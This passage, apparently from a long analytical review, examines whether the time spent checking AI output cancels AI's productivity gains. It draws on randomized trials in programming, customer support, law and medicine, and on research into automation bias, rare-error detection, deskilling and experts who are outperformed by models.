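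The paradox is less general than it sounds because it assumes that the firm sees only results and that a reviewer's pay can't fall below zero. In practice, a firm can record which sources a reviewer opened, and a licensed engineer who signs carelessly may lose the license. Bastani and Cachon themselves point out that oversight costs less when people can predict where the AI will fail, which is another reason to want a usable confidence signal. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that better incentives improved the performance of people working with AI but added to their mental load, so they completed fewer tasks.

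### Rare errors, long outputs and when to stop

Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that checking output can cost more when the output is highly accurate, because human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Naito divides a review into identifying the kind of statement, judging it, and responding to it, for example by writing a reasoned rejection. Greater accuracy lowers only the cost of judging, largely because reviewers check less.

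Lijo's model is compatible with this, even though its checking time falls as errors become rarer, because the time spent per output can fall while the time spent per error found rises. In Lijo's example, a reviewer of a tool with a 10% error rate spends 12 minutes on each output and about 135 minutes for each error found. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer spends less than a minute on each output but about 540 minutes for each error found. A firm doing ordinary office work should care more about the time per output, and one that must find nearly every error should care about the time per error found.

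Higher volume can also cancel out greater accuracy. If AI triples the number of applications to a regulator while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Naito calculates that if total review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers is enough to keep up for only 2.6 years. These growth rates are assumptions, and the argument applies to bodies that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices and journals. A hospital that controls its own caseload may be able to keep up.

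Longer outputs have a similar effect. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers a document that is equally likely to contain no false claims or two. To be 80% sure that the document is clean after finding no errors, a reader must check 5 claims if it contains 10, and 40 if it contains 80. A tool that writes eight times as much in the same few seconds therefore creates eight times as much checking.

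Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems, adds that a checker often can't tell when the job is done. Feigh writes in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026) that people generally know when something they are creating is good enough. A checker doesn't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. Lijo's model supplies a stopping rule, but to use it a worker must know the tool's error rate, the usual time to find an error and the cost of missing one. Few workers know all three, so Feigh's point holds in most offices.

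Feigh notes that finding an error starts another round of correction and checking. In the earlier example of a one-hour task with a 45-minute check, the worker might repair a rejected draft in 10 minutes instead of starting again. If the worker must then recheck the whole draft, and each new version again has a 70% chance of passing, the expected time is about 74 minutes, compared with 68 minutes for redoing rejected work by hand. If the worker can recheck only the changed part, and this takes 10 minutes, the expected time falls to about 59 minutes, which is very close to break-even.

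### Whether better tools make checking cheaper

Feigh says that existing studies do not establish a universal verification tax, and in Frey's own examples the effect of AI varies with the task. An AI assistant raised productivity in customer support by about 14%, while experienced programmers in METR's trial were 19% slower with AI. Frey attributes the difference to the support tasks being standardized and their results easier to judge. If so, tools that make results easier to judge should reduce the tax.

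Suppose a tool links each claim to its source, which cuts the check on the one-hour task from 45 minutes to 20. Under the formula, the 8-minute loss becomes a 17-minute gain, even though the tool is no more accurate. In Lijo's model, easier checking also lets fewer errors through.

AI can do some of the checking. *VeriHarness* (2026) reports computing costs of $1.44 to $3.92 per task for an AI checking system, depending on the model. GDPval's human reviews cost $86 each, though the tasks were different and the AI checks were not a full substitute. When every run of a model had made the same mistake, the AI checker sometimes accepted it as correct. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

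Naito objects, correctly, that somebody must then verify the AI checker. But planned tests can measure how many errors the checker misses, so a person doesn't have to repeat every check. People and AI can also divide the work. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), a method that passed selected cases from AI to people cost 35% to 39% less than using people alone, though its cost nearly tripled when the permitted error rate fell from 5% to 0.01%.

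## Experiments on time saved once checking is counted

The GDPval speedups combine separate estimates of drafting time, review time and acceptance rates. A randomized trial can measure the time saved directly. Researchers randomly choose which people may use AI, or which tasks they may use it on, and time each task until the worker finishes it. The total includes time spent checking, even if nobody records it separately.

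### Experienced programmers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years.

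Each programmer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined, for each task, whether they could use AI. The 246 tasks averaged two hours each, and AI was allowed on 136 of them. The programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

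When the code was ready, another developer on the project usually reviewed it, and the programmer made any changes the reviewer asked for. The programmers reported the time they spent before and after this review, so the total covered prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking and repairing its code, and responding to the reviewer.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw difference was 34%, but the 19% figure corrects for the AI-allowed tasks being slightly harder. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

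The mistaken belief helps to explain how AI could slow the programmers down. They didn't have to use it, and would presumably have stopped if they had noticed that it was making their work take longer.

Checking caused only part of the slowdown. METR staff labeled screen recordings of the programmers at work and found that, on tasks with AI, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up. Without those 11 minutes, it would still take 108 minutes. The 9% may underestimate the time spent checking, since the staff put testing and debugging in a separate category, and some of that is checking too.

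The programmers also lost time on output they rejected. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one reported wasting at least an hour on a problem before discarding all the AI's changes and starting again by hand. Three-quarters of the programmers said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

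- The programmers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it when it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left the AI little to add.
- The projects were large and complex, and the AI coped badly with that.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay.

The evidence was unclear for nine other causes, including that people may have used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment. It counted against six, such as outdated models and an unfamiliar code editor. The study had only 16 programmers, so none of these explanations is firm. But the familiarity explanation fits what the programmers described. The slowdown was larger on kinds of task they knew well, while one programmer who was new to a tool estimated that AI had saved three hours.

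Earlier trials had found large gains on simpler programming tasks. Becker and colleagues cite one by Peng and colleagues, in which programmers with AI finished 56% faster. They had to write a very basic web server that passed a set of visible automatic tests, which did most of the checking for them. The task was also much easier, and the AI had probably seen similar code in training, so the gain can't all be due to the tests.

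### Why the slowdown is out of date

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, after many programmers had moved to AI agents that can carry out whole tasks. The trial covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February as *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
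| First trial, early 2025 (16 programmers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning programmers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new programmers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish that AI saved time. METR calls the data unreliable and thinks the estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that AI would help most were missing. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The lower pay, now $50 an hour, probably made this worse.

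One programmer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a programmer has one such task and nine others that take two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer keeps the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted a substantial time saving. Their predictions were therefore somewhat informative, which makes it more likely that the tasks they held back would have shown larger savings.

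The new trial had other problems. Some programmers said their finished work differed in quality with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. The early-2025 slowdown does not describe current tools, but it remains good evidence that skilled people can misjudge whether a tool is saving them time.

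Models have improved a lot since then. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because every participant used AI, the pilot can't show how either group would have done without it. The task also suits AI, since anyone can measure how fast a script runs.

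### Customer support and standardized work

Frey contrasts METR's first trial with a study of customer support, where AI did much better. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a business software company. The company introduced an AI assistant to agents at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

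Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average (14% in the 2023 working paper, the figure Frey uses). Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%, while the best agents became slightly faster but their conversations got slightly worse. The assistant ran on GPT-3, and the first draft of the study dates from April 2023, so the model was much weaker than those that slowed METR's programmers. The better result must therefore have come mainly from the kind of work the agents did.

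Frey's explanation, that the results are easier to judge, fits the way the assistant works. It suggests replies during a chat, which the agent can send, edit or ignore. Each suggestion is short and may take a few seconds to check. The agent has often dealt with similar problems, and the customer soon reacts if the reply doesn't help. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the assistant may also make no suggestion when it has too little training data on a topic, which spares the agent from reading some of its worst guesses. A programmer reviewing a change to a million-line codebase has none of these advantages.

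The agents also learned from the suggestions. When the assistant broke down, those who had used it were still more productive than before they got it. This is some evidence against the fear that AI will stop juniors from gaining experience, at least in jobs where they read and send each reply themselves.

Even when an AI tool's output is quick to check, the time saved may be small. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a randomized trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, in which about half of 5,940 newer support agents were given an AI assistant for four weeks in early 2024. Agents with the assistant identified the customer's problem 8.2% faster, but that saved only about three seconds. Whole chats, which lasted nearly eight minutes on average, became 1.1% shorter. The assistant helped only with the opening of a chat, and agents used it in about one chat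 in five.

Customers gave slightly higher ratings to agents who had the assistant, but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules determine what an agent may offer, so a quicker diagnosis and a better-worded message don't change whether the customer gets a refund.

Among the best fifth of agents, ratings fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and slightly more customers came back. Automation bias probably doesn't explain this, because these agents used the assistant least and were more skeptical of it. They had begun to spend longer in other chats between replies, so customers waited longer. A tool can evidently disrupt skilled work even when checking its output takes hardly any time.

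### Law, medicine and other professions

Most trials in the professions use made-up tasks in controlled settings, and *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of this research, warned that they often lack realism. The review found that AI reliably speeds up writing but has mixed effects on its quality. In consulting, for example, GPT-4 improved the quality of work on some tasks, but not on the deliberately hard one that Lijo analyzed.

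Researchers have run a series of randomized trials in law, all with students. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and unevenly. *AI-Powered Lawyering* tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. According to Michigan Law (2025), both tools saved substantial time, and the work was considerably better on four of the six tasks.

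Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports on a 2026 trial with about 100 students. Those who used AI to pull together legal sources finished faster, and their work was 50% to 70% better. (Midwest Frontier AI identifies the model as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.) The students who had used AI also did better on the next task, which everyone did without it. Finally, all the students used AI to revise a memo. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse, apparently because some of the stronger students accepted changes they should have rejected.

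These trials timed drafting and checking together. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) came close to timing the checking alone. A default judgment is a ruling for the side that sued because the other side never responded. In debt cases in Los Angeles, court staff must first confirm that the filed documents meet a list of legal requirements, such as that the debt isn't too old to collect. The researchers' tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, read the documents in advance and recommended an answer on each requirement, with a link to the supporting passage.

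After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the tool's recommendations and some without. With recommendations, accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher and students worked 25.9% faster. That shortens a review of all seven requirements from nearly six minutes to a little over four.

| What the student had to confirm | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Time saved |
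|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and that the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Every later owner of the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% (could be chance) |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% (could be chance) |
| A valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Request no larger than the original claim | 90% | 91% | 24% |

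The tool helped most when the answer was a single fact in the papers, which averaged 55 pages per case. A person may need a while to find the date of the last payment but can confirm it at a glance once shown the page. Tracing the owners of a debt takes more reasoning, and the time saving was smaller and less certain. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can find it. That condition is close to the break-even formula, and this trial is good evidence that some professional work meets it.

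The students caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. In 11 of the reviews, the case had a defect serious enough to rule out a judgment. Students with the tool missed two of these defects and students without it missed three, a difference too small to mean much. The court itself had done worse, granting all 92 requests in a sample, including six with defects of this kind.

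But the time saving may not carry over to the court, because its staff already spend about four minutes on a case, roughly what the students needed with the tool. For the staff, the main benefit might be fewer errors.

The form of an AI's output also affects how long it takes to check. Worledge and colleagues cite a trial by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. When AI highlighted the important passages, the students finished 30% sooner with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, likely because a careful reader has to compare a summary with the original, whereas highlighted passages are already part of it.

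In medicine, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a small pilot in which three physicians reviewed 24 reports drafted by AI. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed only about 8% of the text, yet they did not report a significant time saving. They were still responsible for every statement, so they had to verify all of it. This closely fits the argument against AI, but the pilot relied on the physicians' impressions instead of timing them, and the programmers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower.

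A trial in product design gave a more favorable result. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026), who all work at the design software firm Figma, tested the company's own AI tool in a randomized trial with 50 designers and 50 product managers. Among those who finished the tasks, people with the tool took about 20% less time, and the managers gained more than the designers. Counting only the finishers weakens the comparison, because if the tool affected who finished, the two groups were no longer alike, and the difference in time is partly due to that.

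### Work passed to colleagues and errors found later

A trial that times only one worker can overstate the time AI saves if using AI creates work for someone else. METR's first trial counted the time programmers spent on changes after review, but not the reviewers' own time. Suppose AI cuts a two-hour task by 18%, saving the programmer about 22 minutes. If a colleague then needs an extra 22 minutes to review the code, the team has saved no time, but the trial would still record an 18% saving. The extra review time was probably small in METR's first trial, since the programmers submitted code of similar quality with and without AI. It could be much larger when agents write more code than before.

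Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for this effect in the work records of 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the number of finished work items rose only slightly, which could be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. The items did not get bigger either, judging by how long a model predicted each would take.

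Much of the extra code was held up in review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt, so the comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. Even so, the study covers what METR's trials could not, and it is the best evidence here that checking, which often falls to someone other than the person who drafted the code, can take up much of the time saved by faster drafting.

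Errors that surface later are harder to count. METR stopped timing a task when the project accepted the code, so its results would leave out time spent fixing a bug that appeared six months later. In the default-judgment trial, the researchers could count wrong answers at once with an answer key, but they did not measure what a wrong judgment costs the person who has to pay it. Alibaba's three-day follow-up is an exception because it tracked customers who came back. Ratings alone suggested that the assistant had improved the service, but the returning customers showed that it had not solved more problems.

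If researchers followed every piece of work for a year and added up all the time anyone spent correcting it, most users would have moved on to newer models by the end. METR's second trial began only two months after the period its first one covered, and the programmers were already using different tools.

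## Experiments on who notices a wrong output

The third premise of the argument is that only a domain expert can catch an AI tool's mistakes. Researchers test this by showing people AI outputs that contain known errors, some of them planted, and counting how many they miss, which timing a task doesn't show. Most of these experiments come from medicine, where a panel of doctors can decide the correct answers.

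### Lay people with medical questions

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply, and had the model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians graded the AI answers and put 44% of them in a low-accuracy group, mostly because the physicians' verdicts were "maybe" or worse. Then 96 members of the public each read ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written them.

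| Source of the answer | Judged valid by lay readers | How well readers felt they understood it (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.97 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.58 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.48 |

Lay readers rejected only 13% of the low-accuracy answers, along with 5% of the good ones. Their judgments would be nearly useless as a filter, because if a website published only the AI answers they accepted, the share with low accuracy would fall from 44% to 42%.

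The lay readers may have been a little less wrong than they seem, because the physicians who graded the AI answers knew their source. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas those who knew rated the AI's answers much lower. Some answers may therefore have ended up in the low-accuracy group because the graders knew an AI wrote them.

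*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more realistic test with 1,298 people in the UK. Each person read one or two of ten medical scenarios, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

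When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the comparison group, which didn't use them. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the comparison group.

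Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the person's first message left out important details, so part of the trouble arose before there was any output to check. But people were also poor at telling which of the models' suggestions were correct. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People put an average of 1.33 conditions on their final lists, of which 38.7% were correct, compared with the 34% expected if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

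In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice from a model, to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Neither could have known from their own conversation whether the advice was right. A few people did better, some by steering the conversation away from a mistake and one by holding back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it later.

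These models are several generations old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't make a lay user any better at catching them.

Outside medicine the evidence is thinner. Chang-Chien, Shen and Perdana (2026), in *Do Employees Double-Check AI?*, note that research on AI at work has mostly examined whether people adopt and trust it, and has paid little attention to whether they verify its output. They have designed an experiment that plants invented citations in a literature review and logs what people check. In law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed students about their habits. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5 for checking, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. This suggests that people start to check after encountering fabrications, but the survey relied on students' own reports and did not test whether they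 could find errors.

The most encouraging result for non-experts comes from the trial on default judgments, where briefly trained law students became more accurate with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. They had the case file, a fixed list of questions, and a link from each recommendation to the passage behind it, while Shekar's lay readers had only the answer. The third premise therefore looks too broad, because non-experts can often check a claim against a document, even if they have little hope of checking one that requires knowledge they don't have.

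### Fluent text and missing information

One of the HealthTap questions shows the difficulty. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The reply is grammatical, suitably cautious and easy to follow, but it doesn't mention the collapsed lung.

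Weak work used to be easier to spot. People who don't understand a subject tend to write about it vaguely, misuse its terms or contradict themselves, and even an outsider can notice. A language model writes smoothly whether or not it is right, so those cues disappear. Naito cites research showing that people tend to judge a statement true when it is easy to process, and Shekar's lay readers felt they understood even the low-accuracy AI answers better than the doctors'. The idea that fluency makes people check less is still a conjecture. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

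A reader can doubt a false statement and look it up, but to notice an omission, the reader must already know what the text should contain. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

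Litvak tested machines, so the result isn't direct evidence about people, but a human reader has the same difficulty for the same reason. An experienced doctor asks about a collapsed lung out of habit. A non-expert might manage with a written checklist, like the seven requirements in the default-judgment trial, but only if an expert wrote it and the case is ordinary enough for it to cover.

### Doctors given wrong advice

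Experts catch far more than lay people, but wrong advice still misleads many of them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to look at ChatGPT's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

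The doctors with flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. Since the researchers tampered with only half the cases, the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large. If the two groups did equally well on the untouched cases, the doctors with flawed recommendations still got about 54% of the tampered cases right using the adjusted figures, or 62% using the raw ones.

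Both groups had AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice is worse than no advice. Some of the gap between them may come from help that only one group received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study that did compare bad advice with none. Wrong AI recommendations made the 223 health professionals in that study significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

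Radiologists can compare the AI's advice with the image, which ought to protect them from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

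| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Harmless scans rated clear, no AI | Harmless scans rated clear, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments. In the brain scans it seems to have protected readers completely, although each percentage rests on only 30 readings. In the mammograms, even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half right after a wrong suggestion. The mammogram experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so it has the same weakness as the trial in Pakistan. The suggestions also came from the experimenters, not a working tool, and were wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. The figures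 describe what happens when a trusted tool is wrong, but a clinic would also need to know how often its own tool is wrong.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did measure each expert's unaided judgment first. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, and again two weeks later with an AI estimate alongside. AI improved the experts' accuracy overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone accepted a wrong AI estimate. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine found rates of 6% to 11%. The 7% rate is much lower than the mammogram figures, partly because it counts only correct answers that the AI overturned.

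The pathologists assessed half of the images under a time limit. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but when they happened, the final estimates were further from the truth. The pathologists also relied more on the AI when they had less time. Other research is mixed, and in some studies people in a hurry relied on automation less.

Experts with more experience, and those who were confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less, but those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. If a firm asks its reviewers how confident they feel about AI-assisted work, the most confident may therefore be the ones who checked it least.

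The people who gain most from AI are often the least able to tell when it is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Among support agents, novices also gained the most from an AI assistant.

### Why people miss rare errors

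In many of these experiments, a quarter to a half of the AI's advice was wrong. Real tools are usually wrong much less often, and whether Naito is right that accurate output can be harder to check depends on what people do when errors are rare. The evidence on this comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a knife in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a baggage experiment in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that miss rates typically rise from about 10% to 30% or 40% when targets become rare.

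Psychologists explain this with two thresholds that shift as targets become rare. People need more evidence before deciding that an object is a target, and they give up searching sooner, though they can still tell a knife from an umbrella. Training doesn't eliminate the effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners, and drivers notice road hazards less when hazards are rare.

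None of these experiments used AI text, so applying the effect to a lawyer reading a contract summary is an extrapolation. The lawyer could plausibly give up early too, since a reader who has found nothing wrong in 50 summaries will probably skim the next one. But in several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the effect was weaker or absent when people got no feedback on each answer. Constant confirmation that there was nothing to find seems to teach people to expect nothing. People reviewing AI text rarely get such prompt feedback, so the effect might be smaller for them.

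Even at full strength, the effect would not make a more accurate tool more dangerous. If a tool's error rate fell from 50% to 1% and its reviewers missed four times the share of errors, about one-twelfth as many errors would get through. But a firm could overestimate its reviewers if it tested them on a batch in which half the outputs were wrong. They might catch 90% of the errors in that test but only 60% or 70% in ordinary work, where errors are rare. A test like the one Drapeau proposes would therefore have to mix its planted errors with many more correct outputs, which would make it much longer.

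The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including having two people search together and forcing everyone to slow down. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts with many targets and giving feedback during them, but it also produced more false alarms. This offers some support for planting errors in reviewers' work, which Yin and colleagues suggest for a different reason. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better at catching cancers than having each image screened twice.

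### Whether using AI weakens the skill to check

An expert who hands work to AI may gradually lose the skill needed to check it. The best-known evidence is a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, summarized in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centers in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after.

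The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

Zhou lists several reasons for caution. The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed in sex and in how many had sedation. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but others may remain. They did not report how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

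A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 mm across.

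| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. The last column shows no sign of lost skill, and among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. But some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and all of them would have improved with practice anyway, which could hide a small loss.

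Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may search less thoroughly while they are used to having the AI, then recover once it is gone. If so, the Polish result is closer to automation bias carrying over into unaided work than to a permanent loss of skill. That would still matter to a firm whose reviewers use AI every day, because they would never have time away from it to recover. Both studies concern spotting growths on a screen, and a skill such as legal analysis might fade faster or more slowly.

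### When the model outperforms its checker

Researchers usually decide whether an AI answer is wrong by comparing it with an expert's answer, but the expert may be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. The physicists who supplied the problems also supplied the answers.

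Several of GPT-6 Astra's answers seemed wrong at first. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions, and every corrected solution matched Astra's answer. Astra's final score with web access was 49 out of 50, and no other model solved the one problem it missed.

Somebody found these errors by following up disagreements between the model and the answer key. Checking only disagreements can miss mistakes that a model and an expert share, such as the wrong answer in Ahuja's key that one model reproduced.

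The better models' mistakes were also harder to notice. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved 34 of the 50 problems, and GLM 5.3, which solved 21, made some errors that an expert would have found obvious. On one problem, both used formulas for a five-dimensional spacetime when the question was about four dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and its few errors were subtle. Chandra and colleagues add that no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. Even a physicist therefore lacks the expertise to check most of the set, and a firm that needs an expert check would need a different specialist for each kind of problem.

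When a weaker judge has the final say, the result can be less accurate than the model's own answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some doctors access to a language model for diagnosing written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 doctors, those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so most of its advantage was missing from the final answers of the doctors who had access to it. These doctors could consult the model but were not reviewing a finished diagnosis, so some may never have asked it the right question, as happened with Bean's lay users.

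A simple calculation shows when a check does more harm than good. Suppose that the model is right with probability $a$. The checker turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability $d$, and a right answer into a wrong one with probability $r$. Checking improves accuracy only if

$$(1-a)\,d > a\,r$$

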